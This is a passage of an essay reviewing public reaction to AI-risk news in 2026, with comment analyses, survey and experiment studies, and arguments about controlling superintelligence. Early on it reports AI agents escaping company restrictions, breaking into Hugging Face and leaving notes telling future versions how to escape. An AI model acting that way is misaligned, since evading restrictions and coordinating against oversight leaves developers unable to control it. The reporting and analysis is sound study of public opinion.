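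Some of the more dismissive reactions came from users of Bluesky, a social network similar to X. The journalist Casey Newton had posted there about a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had apparently left notes telling future versions of itself how to escape the company's restrictions. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* sorts the hostile replies into three arguments and gives Newton's answers to them. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

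Some users called the break-in a marketing stunt by a company that depends on investors. Newton thought this absurd, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and drawn in the police. He gave more weight to the idea that OpenAI might present a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted this would be worth the damage.

Others objected to any talk of what the models wanted. One user wrote that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action". Newton agreed that describing models as if they had intentions can excuse the people who built them, but he thought a company could be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. In his view, the models broke in because their training had taught them to achieve objectives, not because anyone had programmed them to attack Hugging Face.

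This resembles the disagreement in Hawking's Reddit session of 2015, when sceptics argued that a machine without animal drives would have no reason to be dangerous. In 2026 the sceptics were explaining something that had already happened, so they could no longer say that a machine without feelings would never do it. They argued instead about who was to blame and which words to use.

A third group attributed the attack to the models' training data. "It was trained on Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi," one user told Newton. He replied that if stories about dangerous AI help produce dangerous AI, people should be more worried. The origin of the behavior also matters little to a company under attack.

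Some people who worry about AI also had reservations. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who criticised the claim that the incident proved current alignment methods don't work. Shlegeris suspected that OpenAI had not applied any alignment training to some of the models involved. He feared that people who claimed too much would look foolish if more evidence came out.

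### What New York Times readers wrote

Gabriel Recchia analysed readers' comments on a New York Times article about the Hugging Face incident. A month later, Recchia analysed comments on a guest essay in the same newspaper by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI.

Recchia used Claude Fable, a language model made by Anthropic, to identify the most frequent themes in comments with at least two upvotes and assign each comment to exactly one theme. Recchia then ranked the themes by their total upvotes. For the news report, "existential alarm" ranked first, although the article was not explicitly about extinction.

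The 199 comments that the model sorted for Soares's essay had 4,372 upvotes in total. The table shows nine of the 28 themes. The ranks exclude a group of 14 miscellaneous comments.

| Theme | Comments | Upvotes | Rank by upvotes | Rank by comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greed will keep the race going | 8 | 547 | 1 | 7 (tied) |
| Pause or slow down | 12 | 456 | 2 | 3 |
| AI serves tech oligarchs and capitalism | 14 | 284 | 5 | 2 |
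| Reckless private laboratories | 3 | 263 | 7 | 24 (tied) |
| Existential alarm | 11 | 246 | 8 | 4 (tied) |
| "It's not an agent" | 16 | 200 | 9 | 1 |
| The alarm is marketing | 8 | 152 | 11 | 7 (tied) |
| Science fiction and literature | 8 | 125 | 12 | 7 (tied) |
| The threat is overblown | 4 | 13 | 28 | 18 (tied) |

The most common view in the comments was that AI is not an agent, that people had set it up to act as it did, and that talk of a machine with wishes is misleading. Comments making this point averaged 12.5 upvotes, compared with 68 for comments arguing that greed would keep companies racing despite any warnings, which was the most upvoted view.

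Upvotes are useful because they reflect the views of readers who don't comment, but they are not a poll of those readers. One person can upvote many comments, and earlier comments have more time to collect votes. A few popular comments can also raise a whole theme's ranking. The theme of reckless laboratories, which compares them to "hundreds of privately owned Los Alamos", ranks seventh by upvotes with only three comments.

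The ranking also depends on how finely the model divided the themes. Comments about greed, oligarchs and reckless laboratories all blamed AI's owners. Together they had 25 comments and 1,094 upvotes, a quarter of the total. One could also group the readers who said AI is not an agent, called the alarm marketing or thought the threat was overblown. They wrote 28 comments but received only 365 upvotes. Not all of them thought AI was safe, since a reader can deny that a machine wants anything and still think its makers are dangerous.

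The table counts only comments with two or more upvotes, so it could miss some of the scepticism if many readers wrote that the threat was overblown but nobody else upvoted their comments. Recchia called the results a "mini" analysis of the themes the model identified as most frequent, and did not compare them with the work of human coders, although language models often mislabel how people frame an issue.

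Still, the results support a modest version of Recchia's conclusion that existential risk is now an acceptable subject among the paper's mostly left-leaning readers. Few of them wrote that the threat was overblown, and those who did got almost no support. Their calls for a pause are less surprising, because they were responding to an essay by Soares that argued for stopping.

Other audiences may be less receptive. One person who discussed the results with Recchia had the impression that the most common views on YouTube, Reddit and Hacker News, and among colleagues, were that AI isn't an agent and that the alarm is marketing. Those two themes made up 12% of the newspaper's comments and 8% of the upvotes. The replies Newton received on Bluesky were closer to that impression than to the newspaper's figures. Bluesky's users also lean left, so politics alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

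The 2026 comments also can't show that the newspaper's readers changed their minds. The closest comparison is with the comments on Ezra Klein's March 2023 column about AI risk in the same newspaper. The most popular, with 910 recommendations, came from a parent who had always beaten a daughter at chess, then suddenly began to lose every game, and who expected people to lose to AI in the same way. In the fourth most popular, with 682, a reader wrote that tech workers were building AI for the money and that capitalism, not AI, would destroy humanity. Anger at greed was therefore well established among these readers three years before the break-in. But the 2023 comments were also written after ChatGPT's release, and nobody sorted all of them into themes.

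### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives", and said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had over 150 million views two days later, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). By 13 September it had 169 million views and 790,000 likes, according to the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

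X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the view count doesn't measure how many different people read the post or agreed with it. There was only about one like for every 214 views. But the post did reach people who don't usually discuss AI. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, and an arts reporter asked Forlini in a group chat what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

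The warning itself was not new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's post with earlier ones for the business magazine Fortune, including these:

| Warning | Date | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google and speaks about AI's dangers | May 2023 | Interview in the New York Times |
| Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million views |
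| Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| Employees of AI companies ask for tools to pace AI development | July 2026 | Over 1,100 signatures |
| Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million views within days |

The figure for Sharma covers only the first two days, so it overstates the contrast. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* gives more than 7 million views for his letter, and UnHerd gives over 13 million. Even by UnHerd's count, Coxon's post had about 13 times as many views as Sharma's.

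Forlini and her editor thought the Hugging Face incident had prepared the public by giving it a "tangible example" of AI going rogue. By September Anthropic had admitted to a similar incident, and PBS reports that the two companies made their announcements about a week apart. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the summer's events then dried out. He adds that fear is the simplest story to sell.

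paddo credits the replies instead. Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment at Anthropic, answered that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Other Anthropic researchers backed Coxon's account too. Earlier resignations had mostly met with silence from inside the companies, so readers could more easily dismiss them as one person's opinion.

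Lichtenberg offers a political explanation. Opposition to data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI, had become a majority view in early 2026, partly because people feared higher electricity bills. Many people who had never thought about extinction therefore already had a grievance against AI companies when Coxon posted.

Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, the availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. In a related process called an information cascade, people set aside their own judgement because so many others seem to agree. Both can begin by accident, such as through which accounts shared a post first, and can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence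 that he was more right than Sharma or Hinton.

All of these explanations fit the facts, and one viral post isn't enough to tell which mattered most. The incident alone probably doesn't explain the post's reach, because the employees' letter came soon after the incident and spread much less. As with the warnings of 2014 and 2015, people learned of the danger from insiders and celebrities rather than by being harmed. But Hawking and Musk were famous before they spoke about AI, while few people had heard of Coxon.

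### The wider discovery of p(doom)

Many people first learned from Hubinger's reply that AI researchers estimate p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes an online panic as millions discovered that leading researchers routinely discuss such numbers. It quotes estimates of 10% to 20% from Hinton and up to 20% from Musk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly".

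These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Hubinger was talking about the death of all humans within a decade, while Amodei's phrase could cover much milder outcomes. Axios describes Hinton's estimate as the probability of extinction, but Lichtenberg describes it as the probability of catastrophe. Lambert complains that people use "existential risk" for very different events. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes AI-caused disasters such as attacks on infrastructure seriously.

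Axios points out that a researcher may cite a 10% risk to express great uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Most people outside the AI companies hear a safety warning, and would not board an aircraft whose maker gave it a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Both reactions are reasonable. An estimate given to express uncertainty is poor evidence that the true risk is 10%, but not knowing whether an aircraft will crash is also a reason to stay off it.

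Daily use of AI doesn't help people choose between these interpretations. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that most people find AI only modestly useful, like a smarter Google search, while many of its builders fear it could destroy humanity. People outside the companies could only decide whether to trust Hubinger.

### Is the fear a form of marketing?

According to Axios, people widely saw Hubinger's reply as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. On the marketing view, a company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is.

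The computer scientist Cal Newport made the most developed version of this argument in a New York Times article in June, before the summer's incidents. He called the practice "doom trolling". He was criticising an Anthropic report that said AI might soon design its own successors and that people might lose control of it. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport compares this to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, but that it could do nothing while less careful carmakers existed.

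Newport then condemns the companies whether or not they believe that their products might destroy humanity. If they do, he argues, they must stop at once and do everything they can to stop their rivals. Otherwise, they are frightening millions of people for money. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) quotes him at length on possible motives for doing so. The companies may want to look powerful before selling shares or to attract engineers who share these fears. They may also want rules that burden smaller competitors, a charge that Newport takes from the investor David Sacks.

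Coxon's post gave sceptics more to criticise. Forlini criticises it for offering no proof or specific examples, and quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, said that Coxon wasn't a whistleblower because he had revealed nothing that wasn't already public. Sceptics also found signs that the post was planned. paddo reports that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared it within 15 minutes.

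Such planning shows that Coxon wanted publicity, as most people who resign with a message do. Lambert calls it opportunistic media coordination and thinks nobody involved expected the post to spread so far. Coxon had less to gain from Anthropic's share sale than most of his colleagues. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, which gave him a financial interest in the industry.

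There is better evidence against the claim that OpenAI staged the Hugging Face incident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company paused training afterwards. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a company wouldn't invent an incident that forced it to pause training, though he promises to admit he was wrong if the pause turns out to have had another cause. This argument counts only against the claim that OpenAI made the incident up, since a company can have a real and costly accident and still describe it in a way that makes its product sound impressive.

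Newport's dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that Anthropic thinks AI is extremely dangerous but expects less careful rivals to build it anyway if Anthropic stops. Coxon says this is what the company actually believes. Newport knows this defence and ridicules it in the Ford example. Alexander, who takes it more seriously, guesses that removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10%, and that the most careful company would lose its influence by stopping. One can reject this reasoning as self-serving without concluding that the people who use it are pretending.

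One of Newport's readers pointed out that oil companies had known their business was dangerous and concealed it. Another replied that AI companies were publicizing the dangers of AI for the same purpose, to raise the value of their shares. The oil companies' secrecy is a problem for the theory that warnings about AI are marketing, because those companies evidently expected fear to cost them money. AI companies may expect that too, since Axios reported in September that they were panicking about the public's dislike of AI.

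The motive also has little to do with whether the danger is real. A company could profit from a justified fear, and a sincere researcher could be wrong. In September, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport himself doubted that systems built on language models could become superintelligent by themselves, but warned that one narrow type could do great harm. These are agents with hacking tools and few safeguards that run for days without supervision. He wanted the companies to stop developing them and thought they would lose almost no revenue by doing so.

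His readers also disagreed about the motive. One thought the large companies wanted regulation to keep competitors out. A second answered that the cost of computers already did that. A third answered that start-ups can buy computing power more easily than they can set up a specialised legal department.

### Real incidents and films as reference points

After the Hugging Face incident, commenters could cite a real escape instead of a film, but people still compared AI to fiction. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI's account sounded more like science fiction than a technical report. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, likened the event to "a science fiction plot line". In a Fox News interview quoted by The Daily Wire, Coxon said the technology was "basically out of science fiction".

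These remarks are about real events and use "science fiction" only to convey how strange those events are. None names a film or borrows from a plot, whereas commenters used to cite Skynet as a picture of what AI might do one day. People on either side of the debate can make the comparison. Albergotti credits science fiction writers with inspiring the field of AI safety, while UnHerd dismisses the field's concerns as "hypothetical, science-fiction scenarios" that distract from documented harms. But these remarks come from journalists and a researcher giving interviews, and ordinary commenters may use films differently.

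The comments on Soares's essay are closer to how laypeople talk about the subject. Eight of the 199 discussed it mainly through fiction and literature, including HAL, Skynet, Asimov and the Bhagavad Gita. Another eight discussed damage AI was already doing, such as fraud and invented citations. Nine wanted legal penalties for the break-ins, and four examined how the incident had unfolded. These 21 comments about real events received 474 upvotes in total, compared with 125 for the eight that drew on fiction and literature.

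The comparison probably understates how often readers brought up fiction, because each comment could have only one theme. A comment that mentioned HAL while complaining about greed would have been counted under greed. Readers also had more reason to mention real events, since the newspaper had been reporting on them.

Comments under Newport's September post contain a similar mixture. One reader used "Skynet" as shorthand for rules that only a large legal department could handle. Others compared AI to a virus leaking from a laboratory, the spread of smartphones among children, and Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things". Newport's own comparison, to strapping a garden trimmer to a dog, doesn't refer to a film or assume that AI has a mind.

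Commenters therefore now refer to real incidents as well as films. There is little evidence that the incidents have replaced films, because no count exists of film references in the newspaper's comments from before the incidents. The newspaper's readers may not have relied much on films in the first place, since their favourite comparison in 2023 was a game of chess with a daughter.

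## Whether people changed their minds, or the speakers and the news changed

Online comments about AI could have changed after ChatGPT for three reasons. New people may have joined the conversation, the news may have given the same people other things to talk about, or people may have changed their minds. More than one of these explanations could be true. Most studies of comments can't tell which apply, because they compare texts from different periods without checking whether the same people wrote them.

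### New speakers

An influx of newcomers can change a forum's average even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if long-standing members mention extinction in 10% of their comments about AI and newcomers in 2%, the share of all AI comments that mention it falls from 9.2% to 2.8% when newcomers go from writing 10% of those comments to 90%.

A composition effect can also hide a real change. Suppose that frightening news had meanwhile made both groups twice as likely to mention extinction, so that the rates were 20% and 4%. The forum's share would still have fallen from 9.2% to 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.6%, even though both old and new members were mentioning extinction more often. Departures can distort the figures too. For example, the people who left Reddit during the 2023 dispute over access charges may not have been typical members.

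Following the same accounts over time can help show whether people changed their minds or different people were speaking. Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, did this for American politics on Reddit, using 5.1 billion comments from 34.7 million accounts. They placed each community on a left-right scale according to who commented there, without using the text of the comments. Political discussion moved towards the extremes around the 2016 presidential election, with the share of political comments in far-left and far-right communities rising from 2.8% in January 2015 to 24.8% in November 2016.

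Waller and Anderson then grouped users by the year of their first political comment. Those who started in 2016 wrote 38% of that year's political comments. These newcomers account for about 54% of the rise in polarisation, which was 2.17 times what it would have been if they had only been as polarised as the previous year's average. Few individuals moved far. The share of users who shifted strongly towards the extremes over twelve months was at most 3.3% before 2016 and 11.3% at its peak.

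Newcomers explain only part of the rise in polarisation, because every group that had joined earlier also became more polarised in 2016, all at the same time. Waller and Anderson connect this to outside events. In their data, both new speakers and the news contributed to the rise.

The same method could help explain the changes in comments about AI. If newcomers were responsible, each group's habits would stay the same while the forum's average changed. News would tend to change every group's habits in the same month. Changes of mind from using a chatbot would probably be more spread out, since people started using ChatGPT at different times.

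Studies of AI talk on Reddit have generally compared whole forums or periods rather than following individuals. On r/ChatGPT, following individuals would be difficult because few people posted enough to compare their early views with their later ones. Dai and colleagues found an average of 1.53 posts per person over three years, and only 32 of the 89,346 people posted more than 50 times.

The mix of new and returning posters on r/ChatGPT stayed fairly stable, so a growing share of newcomers probably doesn't explain the trends there. But the newcomers themselves may have changed, since someone who first posts in 2025 is less likely to be a technology enthusiast than someone who joined in the first weeks.

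In Dai and colleagues' data, the 2,253 posts about using ChatGPT for therapy came from 2,052 people, which rules out one kind of composition effect, in which a few talkative users create a trend. It is unclear whether these people first used ChatGPT for other things or came to it for emotional support from the start.

The LessWrong study also did not compare what the same authors wrote before and after ChatGPT, so newcomers could account for part of the forum's shift towards tangible risks.

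New speakers are a much weaker explanation for changes in polls, because pollsters choose whom to ask. An influx of new forum members can't account for the rise in concern that Pew measured in 2023. According to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 1,232 Americans answered the AIMS survey of attitudes to AI in late 2021, and a new sample of 1,169 answered it in April and May 2023. Both samples were nationally representative, so a clear difference between them suggests that public opinion changed, though it doesn't show who changed their minds. ChatGPT is one possible cause, and another is the public debate between the two surveys about whether LaMDA, a Google language model, was sentient.

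### The news

News coverage of AI changed greatly in the months after ChatGPT's launch. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* examined 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of the launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Software labelled the kind of situation that each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a theft. Situations involving danger appeared in 37.7% of the articles before the launch and 44.8% after it. Warnings tripled as a share of all the situations the software found.

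Two coders read 400 of the sentences about danger, 200 from each period. Both judged AI to be the source of the danger about twice as often after the launch as before it. The table shows how many sentences from each period the coders assigned to each type of danger from AI.

| Danger from AI | Before, coder 1 | Before, coder 2 | After, coder 1 | After, coder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified or broad | 26 | 32 | 56 | 61 |
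| Extinction or danger to humanity | 23 | 21 | 33 | 35 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 | 4 | 17 | 16 |
| Jobs | 6 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6 | 0 | 11 | 7 |
| All | 70 | 62 | 128 | 135 |

The researchers attribute the shift first to specific abuses such as fraud, and then to vague threats. But vague threats grew the most in these counts, making up about half of the increase according to the first coder and 40% according to the second. A reader who learns only that AI is "dangerous" has to supply their own idea of how it would go wrong, so this coverage may have alarmed people without changing that idea.

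After ChatGPT's launch, the share of sentences about AI's dangers that concerned extinction fell from about a third to about a quarter. But readers had many more chances to come across the idea, because the software found 861 descriptions of danger before the launch and 8,146 after it. If the hand-coded sentences are typical, sentences about extinction became roughly fifteen times as common. This estimate is uncertain, partly because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. Still, the same coverage could make extinction more familiar to the public while making it less prominent among AI's dangers.

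The mix of news sites covering AI also changed, because some had hardly written about it before ChatGPT. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection date from before the launch. A more alarmed tone could therefore come partly from different news organisations taking up the subject, not only from journalists becoming more worried.

Fiction may also have become less prominent in the news. One coder marked 16 of the earlier sentences, but only one of the later ones, as describing a danger from a fictional story or from text that somebody had prompted an AI to write. The other coder didn't put any sentences in that category, so the evidence for this is weak.

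The timing of changes in the news could explain the changes in online comments. The researchers think ChatGPT's release almost certainly caused the clearest trends, although their method can't prove it. They did not study how the coverage affected readers. Online posts can also influence the news, since journalists report on them. On r/ChatGPT, posts about existential threats rose in early 2023, as they would if news coverage influenced users, but the rise was small and brief, so users there did not simply repeat the headlines.

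Swedish newspapers also emphasize nearer dangers. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched for opinion pieces published between January 2000 and October 2023. They found 318 that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three coders split these up and recorded whether risk was part of each piece's main argument. "Short-term" meant a concrete, current problem, such as biased facial recognition, and "long-term" meant a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence.

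A study of Swedish opinion articles classed 31 as being about short-term risk, 11 as about long-term risk and 32 as not about risk. From January 2023, articles on short-term risk increased much faster than those on long-term risk. The international argument about extinction took place in the same months, but its publicity did not make it the main subject of Swedish opinion pages.

With so few articles, a few writers can determine the result. One mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the 11 long-term articles. No computer scientist wrote one, and 13 of their 15 contributions were about short-term risk. Politicians and non-governmental organisations did not write about long-term risk either. If newspapers had published more philosophers and fewer computer scientists, the balance between short-term and long-term risk might have looked different without any writer changing position.

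The Swedish study is therefore evidence of which arguments reached newspaper readers, not of what they believed. Its coding also depended heavily on individual judgement, since the three coders read different articles. Bruinsma and colleagues briefly tried a language model but found its classification of risk unreliable.

If people take their views of AI from experts, their replies to experts should show some sign of it. For *Exploring the dynamics of interaction about generative artificial intelligence*, Hara, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 50,487 posts on X by people whose profiles contained the word "scientist", "researcher" or "professor", and 36,315 replies. All were posted between ChatGPT's launch and 23 June 2023.

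A topic model sorted the experts' posts into seven groups and the replies into five. Education accounted for 22.4% of the posts and 25.5% of the replies. Experts also wrote about code, search engines and images, while the largest group of replies (32.8%) was about AI models. None of the groups was about extinction or loss of control, though some people may have mentioned these dangers, because broad groups can hide rare subjects. The researchers had also searched for product names such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, so they could have missed posts about superintelligence that named no product.

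Hara and colleagues then read 99 of the experts' posts and 901 replies to see what people were doing in them. In 15% of the replies, people moved the discussion to a related subject, and in 7% they corrected something. When one expert considered listing ChatGPT as a co-author, for example, someone objected that an AI system can't take responsibility for a paper. In another 10%, people supported what somebody had said without adding a new argument.

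This suggests that people did not just absorb what experts told them, contrary to a simple version of the news explanation. But people who reply to a professor are probably unusually confident, and some of them may be experts whose profiles lack the three words. The study also has no replies from before ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the public had become more or less dependent on experts since the warnings of 2014.

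The news may matter most to people who have not used the technology. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two surveys about uses of AI, including decisions on loans, job interviews and the release of prisoners. Acceptance of AI was lower in the second survey. By then only 3.6% of respondents had never heard of ChatGPT, but 51.5% had heard or read about it without trying it. If this second group also became less accepting, they were most likely reacting to what they had read or heard, since they could not have had bad experiences with ChatGPT themselves.

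### Changed minds

Showing that people changed their minds requires knowing what they thought before. Kouloukoui and colleagues provide part of that baseline, with surveys of 1,013 people in 2018 and 1,000 in 2021 and an analysis of about 7.5 million tweets from the same period. Respondents' concern was already high, with 82% concerned about job losses, 87% about privacy and 86% about services becoming less human. The researchers describe this concern as constant, while the perceived benefits of AI increased modestly. The tweets also contained ethical worries, especially about the use of algorithms.

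Given these figures, Reddit users who wrote more about jobs and privacy after ChatGPT may have been expressing worries they already had rather than new ones. When more than four in five people are already concerned about something, that share can't grow much, but people can still mention their concern far more often. Kouloukoui and colleagues' data end before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether this happened. Repeating both the survey and the analysis of posts could reveal a change in what people write without a change in what they think.

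Experiments can show more directly whether reading about AI changes opinions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a common criticism of warnings about extinction, which is that they draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific:

- 1 February 2024, with 3,000 Americans
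- 21 May 2024, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons
- 13 June 2024, with 4,800 Americans

Nobody took part in more than one experiment. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, all about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or all about benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each was within ten years and how much it would matter.

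Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Compared with the control group, ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also found an increase of 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. A few headlines can change people's opinions slightly, at least for a few minutes.

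The same headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the result most favourable to the critics, but after correction it was just short of significant (p = 0.051). When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people, readers rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

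In every group of the third experiment, participants thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms. They rated the impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

This is the best evidence that concern about extinction and concern about present harms can grow together. It is less informative about attention, because a participant can rate every danger highly, while someone writing a comment usually has to choose one or two. Discussion of extinction could therefore displace discussion of other harms in a forum without making anyone less concerned about them. The experiments also measured opinions right after people read the headlines. Months of news could have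 a larger effect because of repetition, or a smaller one because people stop paying attention.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) followed the same people, but only for one evening. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who has long warned of extinction from AI, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

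Before and after the event, audience members estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the researchers report as 50% and 70%.

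That 20-point rise exaggerates how much people changed their estimates, because it is the distance between the middles of two neighbouring ranges. The average estimate rose by only 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
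|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew less about the subject changed more. Their estimates before the event did not differ noticeably from those of better-informed people, so a lower starting point does not explain the larger change. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been more receptive to the counterarguments, but only two experts lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance.

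The audience was not typical. These people had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who attend such a talk may also be easier to persuade than those who stay away.

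Persuasion may not explain all of the change. The answers were anonymous, but people who have just listened to a speaker may still feel some pressure to agree with him. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. Nobody asked the audience again weeks later, when the talk's effect might have faded.

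Still, the Harvard survey is good evidence that some people revise their estimates after hearing the arguments, and newcomers to the subject may revise theirs most. This makes it harder to tell whether a forum's views shifted because new people joined or because people changed their minds. Someone who joins because of ChatGPT may have no firm opinion about extinction at first, then read the arguments there and become worried within weeks. A study that groups users only by the year they joined would count that person as a newcomer who was already worried.

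## How people think AI goes wrong

A probability of catastrophe, like the ones people gave at the Harvard event, doesn't show how they think it would happen. Someone can become more worried without changing their view of how AI would go wrong, or change that view and stay equally worried. To distinguish these changes, researchers have to record people's reasons as well as their topics and ratings.

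### Where optimists and pessimists part

*Why They Disagree* does this for guests of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series that often covers AI. The September 2026 version covers almost 500 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. The guests are mostly experts or people close to the field, not a lay community, but they had two or three hours to explain themselves, so their arguments show what fairly complete reasoning about AI risk looks like.

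Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third produced the final version. Each premise is a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. The models also added premises that the guest's argument needed but left unstated. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against summaries written by language models, so they would not have noticed anything the summaries left out.

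One of these arguments comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can keep a superintelligence under control for ever. It has eight premises:

1. A perpetual motion machine is impossible (fact).
2. Controlling a superintelligence permanently would take a "perpetual safety machine" (definition).
3. Guaranteeing permanent safety is equivalent to writing the most complex software ever without a single bug, and keeping it that way for a century or more (cause and effect).
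4. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely (fact, unstated).
5. AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves, and will come into contact with malevolent people (forecast).
6. An existential catastrophe allows no second chance (fact).
7. Mathematical checks of software can approach certainty but never reach it, especially if the software modifies itself (fact).
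8. A system that modifies itself can store parts of its code elsewhere, which makes guarantees about it impossible to maintain (cause and effect).

Yampolskiy concludes that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee. His first two premises form an analogy, and the next two give reasons the task is so hard. Premise 5 is why the problem never ends, and premise 6 is why one failure would be enough. The last two premises rule out mathematical proof as a solution.

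The analogy is the weakest part of the argument because the laws of physics forbid perpetual motion, but no known law forbids controlling an AI. Even if all eight premises are true, they establish only that there is no guarantee, not how likely a failure is.

The AI scientist Yann LeCun calls the catastrophic risks overstated and manageable. The study traces his dispute with Yampolskiy to three disagreements that would remain even if they settled all the others. LeCun expects AI to become more intelligent gradually, so that developers can add safeguards as it does, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep changing themselves. LeCun also thinks that good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. Yampolskiy assumes that the first failure would be fatal, in which case neither would help.

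The study treats LeCun's and Yampolskiy's conclusions as incompatible, but a person could accept both. Similarly, air travel is manageable even though nobody can guarantee that no aircraft will crash. The two disagree mainly about whether humanity could recover from a failure.

The researchers compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that 82% had contradictory conclusions, compared with 37% of pairs about jobs. The table shows what the root disagreements were about. The expected share is the share each kind of premise would have if people disagreed about it in proportion to how often they used it.

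| Kind of premise | Existential risk, expected | Existential risk, found | Jobs, expected | Jobs, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about how AI causes harm and what will happen next, which makes failure models central to the dispute. Their other disagreements were mostly about definitions. They seldom disagreed about the present state of the world or about whether extinction would be bad.

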